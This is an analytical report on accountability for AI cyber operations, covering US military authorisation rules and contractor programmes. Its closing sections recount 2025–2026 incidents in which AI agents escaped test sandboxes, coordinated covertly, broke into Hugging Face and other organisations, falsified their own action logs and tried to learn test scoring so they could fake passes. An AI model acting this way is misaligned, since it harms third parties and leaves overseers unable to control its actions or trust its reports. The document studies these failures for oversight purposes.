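NotPetya's makers also had time to consider the consequences. Either they understood that the malware would leave Ukraine and accepted the harm, or they released something they did not understand. They are responsible in both cases because, like the drunk driver, they made the important choice before they lost control and the hospital's screens went dark.

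### Whether careful design is enough

A defender of cyber operations could reasonably cite Stuxnet as an example of restraint. It infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran with no known physical damage, and an air raid on Natanz would probably have killed people. Langner writes that digital weapons cause less collateral damage than conventional ones. NotPetya shows the value of Stuxnet's target conditions, because it lacked them and shut down a hospital group's systems for a week.

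But the design limited the harm better than it limited the spread, and the spread caused problems of its own. Owners had to find and remove Stuxnet from computers that had nothing to do with uranium. The spread also helped researchers discover it, which ended the operation and exposed the earlier version. A target condition cannot stop other people from learning from a program, and Langner warned that every serious attacker would study Stuxnet's techniques. Roughly 30 countries had offensive cyber programmes at the time.

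Careful design also depends on makers wanting to be careful. No technical improvement would have protected Heritage Valley from people willing to release NotPetya as it was.

### When the program can change its limits

Stuxnet's limits stayed the same after release, so researchers could later read them in the code and work out what its makers had permitted. A program that rewrites itself might change or remove its limits, including an end date that an officer had approved. The program in operation would then differ from the version the officer approved.

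Even a small chance of such a change matters when there are many copies. Suppose that each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its end date through an error in rewriting. The chance that at least one of n copies loses it is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

With 12,000 copies, the number of infections that Symantec traced, the probability that at least one copy has lost its end date is about 70%. With 100,000 copies, it is over 99.99%. These probabilities use an invented error rate and assume that errors are independent. The surviving copies are a particular concern because only those that have lost the limit continue to spread after the end date.

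The obvious remedy is to keep the limits where the program cannot rewrite them, but an attacker on somebody else's network has few physical barriers like the racks in a plutonium store to rely on. The program's developers could make part of the code unchangeable, but they would have to show that the rest of the program could never change or bypass it.

Stuxnet chose its targets by comparing equipment with a fixed description, which a supervisor could read and question. An AI system told to find "the machines that matter to enrichment" would instead apply criteria it had learned, and nobody could check those criteria against every network it might enter. The fixed description could prevent sabotage of the wrong equipment, but it could not guide Stuxnet straight to Natanz. A system that chose its route more selectively might have reached the plant with far fewer infections. That is a real argument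 for AI in such operations, but it depends on the system recognising unfamiliar networks correctly when its makers cannot watch it.

Malware that alters itself would also make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The 3,280 copies of Stuxnet that Symantec collected came from only three variants, so investigators could compare them and reconstruct what had happened. If every copy of a piece of malware were different, investigators might find the code that damaged a hospital but be unable to tell whether a person had written or approved it.

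## AI agents in the US military's cyber commands

No government has admitted to authorising Stuxnet. American law now sets out who may order a military cyber attack and whom the Defense Department must tell afterwards, although the detailed approval process is secret. Congress wrote most of those laws before the armed forces had AI agents to do part of the work. In 2026, officials described their tests of such agents, and one argued that existing military rules were enough to govern them.

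### How the United States authorises an operation

The defence act for fiscal 2012 affirms that the Defense Department may conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction, under the same law of war as physical attacks. In 2018, Congress gave advance permission for one type of operation, as Deeks (2020) explains in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* The president and the secretary of defense must determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks on the United States. They may then authorise the secretary to take "appropriate and proportional action" through the commander of US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations. Against other opponents, a president could try to rely on his constitutional powers as commander-in-chief.

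The approval process is in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified document from Trump's first term that is older than NSPM-11. Members of Congress struggled for months to get access to NSPM-13.

Military lawyers review new weapons and advise commanders on particular attacks. Deeks notes that they do this without civilian lawyers from other departments, and that during a conflict they need not consult the Defense Department's own general counsel.

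| Stage | What is public | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation by the president | The laws that allow it | The approval process in NSPM-13 |
| The commander's order | That the secretary acts through Cyber Command's commander | The orders |
| Legal review | That military lawyers review cyber weapons | Their findings on particular weapons |
| Coordination with other agencies | That an older edition of military doctrine required national-level approval | Which agencies can object, and who settles the dispute |
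| Reports to Congress | The deadlines | The reports |

The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* require the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation. According to Deeks, an operation is sensitive if it has a medium or high probability of retaliation, detection or collateral effects, and is meant to have effects outside the areas where the United States is already fighting. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* set the same deadline for reporting the use of a cyber weapon and require a quarterly summary of the legal reviews. The committees also receive quarterly briefings, which the U.S. Code says must include clandestine operations.

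These deadlines suit a single strike better than an agent that works for weeks. The 48 hours run from the end of the operation, so if an agent spends 30 days inside a foreign network, the department might argue that it need not notify Congress until day 32. Reporting after the first effect would be more useful, but the deadline's wording does not clearly require it. The legal review has a similar weakness, because the lawyers may have examined an earlier version of the agent.

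### Cyber Command's promise

Brigadier General Reid Novotny is Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, and his job covers offensive and defensive operations. In April he said that the command was testing several levels of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

This is an official's assurance, not a published rule, and what it restricts depends on how Cyber Command defines "out of the loop." A strict definition would rule out agents that lose contact with their operators for hours, while one that requires only human approval of the launch would rule out very little. Britain's commitment to predictable and controllable cyber tools is equally hard to verify, but it covers the tool's behavior as well as human oversight.

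Novotny also said that existing military rules cover the danger of an AI system attacking civilian infrastructure. He said operators would know about a country's hospitals and schools before training a model to attack its networks, and would then test whether the model did what they intended. He is right that the law of war needs no new clause to protect hospitals from AI agents. But an agent would still have to recognise which machines a hospital depends on, and the law does not specify how many tests would prove that it can.

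Cyber Command's approach to buying AI also makes testing harder. This is its first year with dedicated funding for AI programmes, and it is spending part of the money on infrastructure that lets operators switch between models, including open-source Chinese ones. Switching protects the command if a supplier withdraws or falls behind. However, two models given the same instructions may make different mistakes, so a commander who trusts an agent because of its test results needs new results when its model changes.

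### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the cyber force, is building its own agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed Task Force Lexington at a conference in Augusta, Georgia. The task force started in April and has about eight to ten members under a lieutenant colonel. It creates agents for particular jobs, such as developer, data engineer or "exploitation analyst", and took about 45 days to build agents that copied how people work.

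Eubank described mostly defensive uses. Agents search the Defense Department's own network for intruders every day and play the attacker in exercises. But he also called this a turning point in how the Army will "operate, secure, defend, and attack the network".

Eubank said that the task force trains agents to the same standard as people, and that humans oversee their missions. An agent that makes a mistake learns the correct method and retrains. A shared standard lets commanders compare an agent with a soldier in a familiar way, but a pass is weaker evidence of general understanding in an agent. An examiner can assume that an analyst who recognises a hostile program in an exercise has some general understanding of networks, whereas an agent may have learned a clue that happens to work in the exercise, as the image classifier learned to look for snow. Retraining may correct one mistake and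 introduce another, so the agent should take the whole test again.

Eubank said that his staff ask every day whether a human should answer for a given risk or an agent can. For now, he said, "humans are all responsible for risk", and the command has not let any agent assume risk on its own behalf. This policy is sound, but the staff's question combines making a decision with being accountable for it. A commander can let an agent make a decision but cannot make it accountable, because it has no career to lose and nobody can punish it. If the Army later lets an agent "assume risk", a person will still have to answer for that choice.

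The command has avoided the most advanced commercial models, partly because of their cost and partly because of concerns about the lack of AI governance. Other agencies have not avoided them. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

### More autonomy in wartime

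The Army may not keep the same level of oversight in a war. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise in which executives from 14 technology companies considered a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks in repeated waves, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The exercise was a discussion, not a simulation, so it could not show how well agents would have coped.

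Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement in cyber defence should depend on the situation, with more risk accepted in wartime. (Pugh had criticised the 2024 framework while at the R Street Institute.) Eubank concluded that his command needed a "risk acceptance continuum" for cyber defence, a scale showing when agents may act alone.

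The idea makes sense because the cost of waiting for a human changes. Let p be the chance that an agent makes the wrong decision, q the chance that a human does, E the cost of a wrong decision and W the cost of waiting for the human. On average, letting the agent act alone is better if

(p − q) × E < W

Suppose that wrongly isolating part of a network causes 200 hours of lost service, and that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a human 0.5%. The agent's extra mistakes then cause an average of three hours of lost service per decision. The human should therefore decide if waiting for one causes an hour of lost service in peacetime, but the agent should decide if waiting causes ten hours during an attack.

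But an enemy at war will also try to fool the agent. If this raises its error rate to 10%, its extra mistakes lose 19 hours per decision, and the human should go back to making the decision. The figures are invented, but they show that urgency alone cannot justify more autonomy. The Army also needs to know, before a war, while there is time for tests, how often its agents fail when a skilled opponent is trying to mislead them.

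Averages also hide rare disasters. A defensive agent that disconnects an office from the network does limited harm, but an offensive agent that disables a foreign hospital may start a conflict that no later decision can reverse. A scale the Army designs for protecting its own networks should not automatically apply to attacks on other people's networks.

### The control deficit

Four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, writing in a personal capacity, are less confident than Novotny about the existing rules. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and the means of using them responsibly. It has four dimensions:

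1. **Technical weaknesses.** Agents behave inconsistently, lose track of long operations and are open to manipulation by an adversary.
2. **Lack of trust.** Operators often cannot tell why an agent acted, so they cannot predict what it will do next.
3. **Insufficient governance.** The rules for cyber operations, including the law of war, assume that a person is making the judgments.
4. **Escalation.** Advances in AI help adversaries as well, which puts pressure on armed forces to deploy agents before they are ready.

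The paper argues that these problems reinforce one another. Operators distrust unreliable agents, so armed forces hesitate to use them, and officials gain too little experience to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries press ahead, which makes it more urgent to fix the technical weaknesses. If the argument is right, a better model or a new policy would achieve little by itself.

The first step of the argument is already dated. Dotterrer and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated adversaries were still out of reach, partly because a leading model never completed a realistic multistage operation in tests. Since then, according to Just Security, OpenAI models have found and used previously unknown flaws to break into other companies' systems during a test. Capable agents may remove the hesitation that was expected to slow adoption. Officers may then trust them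 too readily, making automation bias a bigger problem than distrust.

The paper's points about governance have lasted better. The researchers found that recent executive orders encouraged the use of AI in cybersecurity but produced no new policies, laws or authorities for using it in cyber operations. They want agents to flag low-confidence decisions so that people need not check every action, but this helps only if an agent's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. Longer explanations are not a simple remedy either, because they can overload the operator.

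One safeguard, the "Agents Rule of Two", shows why offensive work is unusually difficult. It says an agent should not have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take consequential actions all at once. An AI office assistant can usually do without one of these, but an offensive agent is likely to need all three because it has details of a secret mission, reads whatever is on an adversary's computers and can disable them. A commander who cannot follow the rule could still require a person to approve each consequential action.

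### What a commander would need to know

A commander has to know roughly how large a risk is before accepting it. The law of war and the approval process limit what an operation may do, but they do not measure how likely an agent is to stay within those limits. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, but it excludes cyber tools.

She would first need to know how many tests the agent had passed, and what a clean record proves. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about

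p = 3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 perfect tests, the agent could still make a mistake 1% of the time. If it then made 1,000 similar decisions in an operation, she should be prepared for as many as ten mistakes. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, her staff would need about 30,000 tests without a single error.

Even that calculation is valid only if the tests resemble the operation. Dotterrer and colleagues report that agents have succeeded in imitation networks and then found nothing on live company networks. An agent that mistook an unfamiliar hospital system for a military one would be more dangerous than one that found nothing, and a test network without hospital systems would not reveal the problem.

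The commander would also need to know who else could influence the agent. AI models do not reliably separate instructions from the text they are reading, so an adversary could plant text that redirects an agent. Because she cannot assume the agent will always obey her, she should ask what it could do if redirected. She should also know what it does when it loses contact and whether it carries a separate program that can shut it down. Finally, she would need a record of its actions that the agent could not alter, so that she could explain a mistake afterwards.

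Most of this evidence has to come from engineers and testers, so a commander can formally accept a risk she cannot judge. Novotny's claim therefore holds for the rules about what Cyber Command may attack, but it is much weaker for the rules about what the command must know before it lets an agent take part. Classified orders may contain such rules, but outsiders cannot assume they do.

### What Congress can see

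Deeks expected the growing autonomy of cyber tools to weaken legislatures in three ways. Members might not know that a tool exists or understand what it does. They would have no chance to comment before it acted, because speed is the main reason for using it. And they would struggle to establish afterwards what had happened, since journalists have no battlefield to visit and even experts may not understand the tool's decisions.

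The second problem partly predates AI. American presidents already claim the power to use force without asking Congress unless its scale amounts to war, and a cyber operation that puts no troops in danger will rarely reach that level. Deeks's distinctive point is that an exchange between two autonomous systems could escalate seriously before the 48-hour notice reached Congress.

Lawmakers also depend on officials who may misunderstand their own systems. In 2013, the US intelligence chief admitted that the National Security Agency had unintentionally given a court false information about a surveillance programme. He blamed this largely on the complexity of the technology and the lack of a shared understanding of it within the agency.

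Other democracies also have rules that would not cover such operations, because the rules were designed for sending forces abroad and an agent can reach a foreign network without any soldier leaving the country. German armed forces need parliament's approval before most deployments abroad. The French government must notify the National Assembly within three days of intervening, and needs its approval to continue after four months. In Britain, by convention, the House of Commons debates major deployments beforehand.

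Autonomy could also strengthen oversight, as Deeks recognised. Programmers have to decide in advance what an autonomous tool may do, which gives diplomats and civilian lawyers a chance to influence its limits. They rarely get that chance when an officer decides during an operation. The 2018 law may also limit such tools. It requires officials to identify which of the four countries is behind a campaign, so they could not easily use it to justify a tool that strikes back at any attacker.

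Deeks wanted legislatures to specify where and against whom the armed forces may use autonomous cyber tools, which effects are tolerable, and what safeguards must keep an exchange from escalating. Legislatures could also require the effects to be reversible. Congress can set such limits without approving individual operations, so secrecy and speed are weaker objections to them. She also proposed sending the notices to more committees and having independent experts with security clearances review how agencies use the technology.

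### Private firms working for the government

On 12 August 2026, President Trump created a programme that brings private companies into offensive cyber operations. It follows a March cyber strategy that included a promise to "unleash the private sector" (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, 2026). The memorandum that sets out the terms, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), puts the programme under the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, not Cyber Command.

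Vetted American companies may propose operations to spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their computers. Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposal, consult each other and give written approval. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The target must not be part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but officials must assume a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

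A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approved operation must stop and report this immediately. The departments may also require it to deposit at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The directors had 60 days, until about 11 October, to write the detailed procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) warned that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the programme worked.

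The memorandum does not mention AI agents, and Just Security points out that nothing in it excludes them. The duty to stop and report, in particular, would work less well with agents. It begins when the company discovers a problem, and by then an agent may have entered many wrong computers. A company that monitors its agent closely will also discover, and have to report, more violations than a careless competitor.

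### Who would answer for a contractor's agent

Suppose the directors approve an operation against a criminal gang's server. A company's agent disables the server, which also holds a small foreign clinic's appointment system. The directors would have to explain why they approved the operation, and the company would have to show that it followed its contract.

The company's conduct would count as the government's own under American law because the company would be working under the government's direction, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). But the law firm finds it unclear who would carry out the operations. The memorandum lets the directors approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that companies might only supply tools and proposals while officials run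 the operations. This matters for the clinic because it determines whether a company employee or a government official was supposed to supervise the agent.

The contracts would set how the company and the government share the cost of operations that exceed their limits. The clinic would not be a party to those contracts. The memorandum gives it no right to sue and does not say that a forfeited deposit would go to victims. Three victims of NotPetya together lost nearly $1 billion, about a thousand times the minimum deposit.

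Just Security proposes eight safeguards for AI in the programme. Agents would undergo realistic tests before use, and senior officials would certify them as fit. Staff would monitor them in real time and be able to shut them down, and logs would be protected against tampering. Agents would have a narrower range of targets than the rest of the programme, and their companies would face stronger penalties. Congress would receive the certification decisions and reports of any operation that exceeded its limits.

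These measures would supply much of the evidence that a military commander also needs. They would not guarantee a supervisor enough time to use the shutdown control, so the directors would still have to decide which of an agent's actions require approval. The reports to Congress would fill a clearer gap, because the published memorandum requires an annual report to two White House officials but none to Congress, and the 48-hour rule covers only military operations.

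## AI agents that broke into real systems, 2025 and 2026

AI agents have already broken into the systems of real organisations. In 2025, spies used them against about thirty targets. The spies are plainly responsible for the attacks they ordered, even if they supervised the agents loosely. In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Nobody had told them to, so the inquiries that followed have focused on who was watching the agents and who could have stopped them.

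### A spying campaign with few human decisions

Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious use of its Claude models in mid-September. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the affected organisations.

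Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in an operation, such as before Claude moved from studying a target to breaking in, and when deciding what data to keep. If thirty targets had each gone through all of these points, the attackers would have made 120 to 180 such decisions.

Some researchers doubted that Claude worked so independently. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security executive, who did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others compared Claude with hacking tools that have automated parts of the job for years. Outsiders could not check the estimate because Anthropic published few technical details. Anthropic also reported that Claude often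 overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which suggests that the attackers had to check more of its work than the estimate implies.

The percentage is a poor measure of control because it does not show who made the important decisions. The attackers could refuse at each approval point and presumably had time to think, but they lacked reliable information. An operator may have approved the next step because of a valuable finding that Claude had made up, and between approvals he did not know exactly what Claude was doing on the victim's network. By the four-question test, he had meaningful control over whether an operation went ahead, but much less over how Claude carried it out.

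The attackers are still just as responsible, because they chose the targets and wanted the intrusions to happen. Someone who hires a burglar is responsible for the burglary even if he does not know which window the burglar will use. But the victims have no one who will answer to them, because no government has accepted responsibility for the campaign. Only Anthropic, whose safeguards the attackers got past, has explained itself in public.

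### What OpenAI had authorised

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent had to break into a program by using one particular flaw. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI said in a technical report published on 26 August that staff had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

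Nobody authorised the agents to access Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

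OpenAI's choices made it more likely that agents would break these instructions. The exercises included 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of these 198 are impossible, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other were among the 198. It had also trained the experimental model to be persistent and to collaborate, and in some training exercises it had unintentionally rewarded the model for going outside the limits of its task. This behaviour became more common as training continued.

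Such tests are useful because a company must know what its model can do to a computer network before it can design suitable safeguards, and a test with the safeguards on may hide the danger. This reasoning is sound only if the sandbox contains the model, and by early July OpenAI's staff had evidence that it might not.

### The warnings before the attack

The main events took place over about eight weeks.

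| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an internal software service to fail. Staff found signs that an intruder had taken it over, shut it down and began repairs |
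| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, discover the connection and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The staff on call on 27 June deserve some sympathy, because the activity was still inside OpenAI's research environment and a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. However, they also knew that the agents were exchanging messages, which was not part of the test. They had the power to stop the activity and apparently had some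 of the information they needed, but they did not understand what that information meant.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, staff had found that an internal service had been compromised at the highest level of access. They removed a shared password and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but they treated the event mainly as a software fault, even though the agents would keep looking for other faults. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. In its report, the company does not name the person who approved the restart.

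The makers of NotPetya had no known way to stop it after release, but OpenAI's staff could have ended their test at any time before 11 July. Someone at the company knew at least part of what was happening during the first ten days of the agents' known misconduct after the June alert. The failure therefore came more from poor judgment and communication than from a lack of technical means to stop the agents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

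OpenAI has since changed the rule for alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts go to people on duty at all hours. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

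OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. The rule's success will also depend on the number of false alarms, because staff who pause a dozen harmless experiments a week will come under pressure to decide faster.

### Who told the victim

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and had locked the agents out by 13 July. It knew an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July.

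OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found credentials, including passwords, that belonged to Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

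Nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended, OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. The discovery depended partly on luck, because the alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI. Hugging Face might have identified the source anyway, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. A smaller victim with less expertise might never have learned who was responsible.

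The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, adds that the agents gained access to five customer datasets but that Hugging Face found no effect on other models, applications or software packages. OpenAI identified two other services on which agents had used customers' accounts or applications without permission.

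### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents assigned jobs to others. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

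In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused, but others took part because they expected it to help the group. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could fake a pass. The agents believed a program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI was not running one. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to score well without regard to OpenAI's reasons for running the test.

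The agents were supposed to work alone, so a single exchange between them was enough to show that the test had gone wrong. Staff found one in June. Supervisors did not need to read all 70,000 messages to detect the failure. At 30 seconds a message, that would have taken one person about 583 hours, or more than 24 days without sleep.

What ended most of the activity is also unclear. A large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but they do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest. While the attack was going on, OpenAI did not yet know about it, and nobody there is known to have decided to stop it.

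### An investigation on the company's terms

The investigators depended on OpenAI for access. They spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages. OpenAI chose the period they could examine. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, but the investigators could disclose these terms and say whether the removals mattered. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

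METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stood by their findings. Because they had so much to read, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They warned that the model might have made mistakes or described the agents' conduct too favourably.

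The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but a skilful falsification would have been harder to find. The company under investigation had selected the evidence, and the agents had been able to alter part of it.

The investigation still revealed much that OpenAI might otherwise have kept private, and the company twice invited the investigators back to give them more data. Its terms were better suited to explaining the agents' behaviour than to judging whether managers had acted reasonably. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that also carried *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's restrictions and wanted the sort of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The Decoder's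 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

### The other cases of 2026

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, got into systems they should have left alone. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach happened in April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

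KPBS reports that Meta also found its AI systems had hacked into places they should not have been. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, was involved in cases at Meta and Google. Another case concerned the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and led to a hearing in Australia.

The table compares the three best-documented sets of intrusions.

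| Case | Task given | Supervision | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who has answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Break into about thirty organisations | Attackers approved a few major steps | By Anthropic, in mid-September | By Anthropic, about two months later | No government; Anthropic has explained its own part |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Solve security exercises in isolation | Automatic alerts and on-call staff | By Hugging Face during the attack, and by OpenAI a week after it ended | By Hugging Face three days after the attack ended, and by OpenAI eight days after | OpenAI, which also faces a lawsuit |
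| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | Tests were misconfigured | By late July | By Anthropic, three to four months after the earliest breach | Anthropic, in a public statement |

Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured tests. A developer that uses an outside testing firm can also blame a mistake by that firm. Both explanations may be true, and they can help engineers prevent the next breach, but they only explain how an agent got out. The developer still decided to give a model the ability to attack computers, to reduce its safeguards and to trust a particular sandbox. If the testing firm made a mistake, both companies may have to explain themselves, but the developer was still responsible for checking how the firm would run the test.

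The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. After the events of June and early July, it was foreseeable that the agents would look for some route, though probably not that they would take this one, which involved flaws nobody had previously reported.

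### What the companies stopped

OpenAI removed ExploitGym from use on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the experimental model and its derivatives. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted cyber tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

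OpenAI soon halted work again after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company ended that training run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

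The September case is mixed evidence about OpenAI's reforms. An agent got past the company's controls less than a month after it had described stronger ones. But staff stopped much more than the affected run, whereas in July they had repaired the faults and carried on. All of these pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when each would end. Major developers have since signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but KPBS notes that it is not binding.

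### Inquiries and a lawsuit

State officials acted first, when a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. The word "released" is misleading if it suggests a product launch, because OpenAI was using the model internally. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would therefore not have covered this test.

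In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate sets of questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked 16 and gave the company until 1 October to reply. He called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026), and he also called the decisions of the company's leaders reckless (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The leaders' decisions are the right place to look for accountability, because the on-call staff could only advise on one test, while the leaders decided how many people watched the tests and what those people were expected to do.

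On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

California took the strongest action. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the suit, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how carefully it ran its tests. He also alleges that agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks,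 Safety Failures*.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. The cases may vary widely in severity, from an attack on another company to a single forbidden web request. California says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation.

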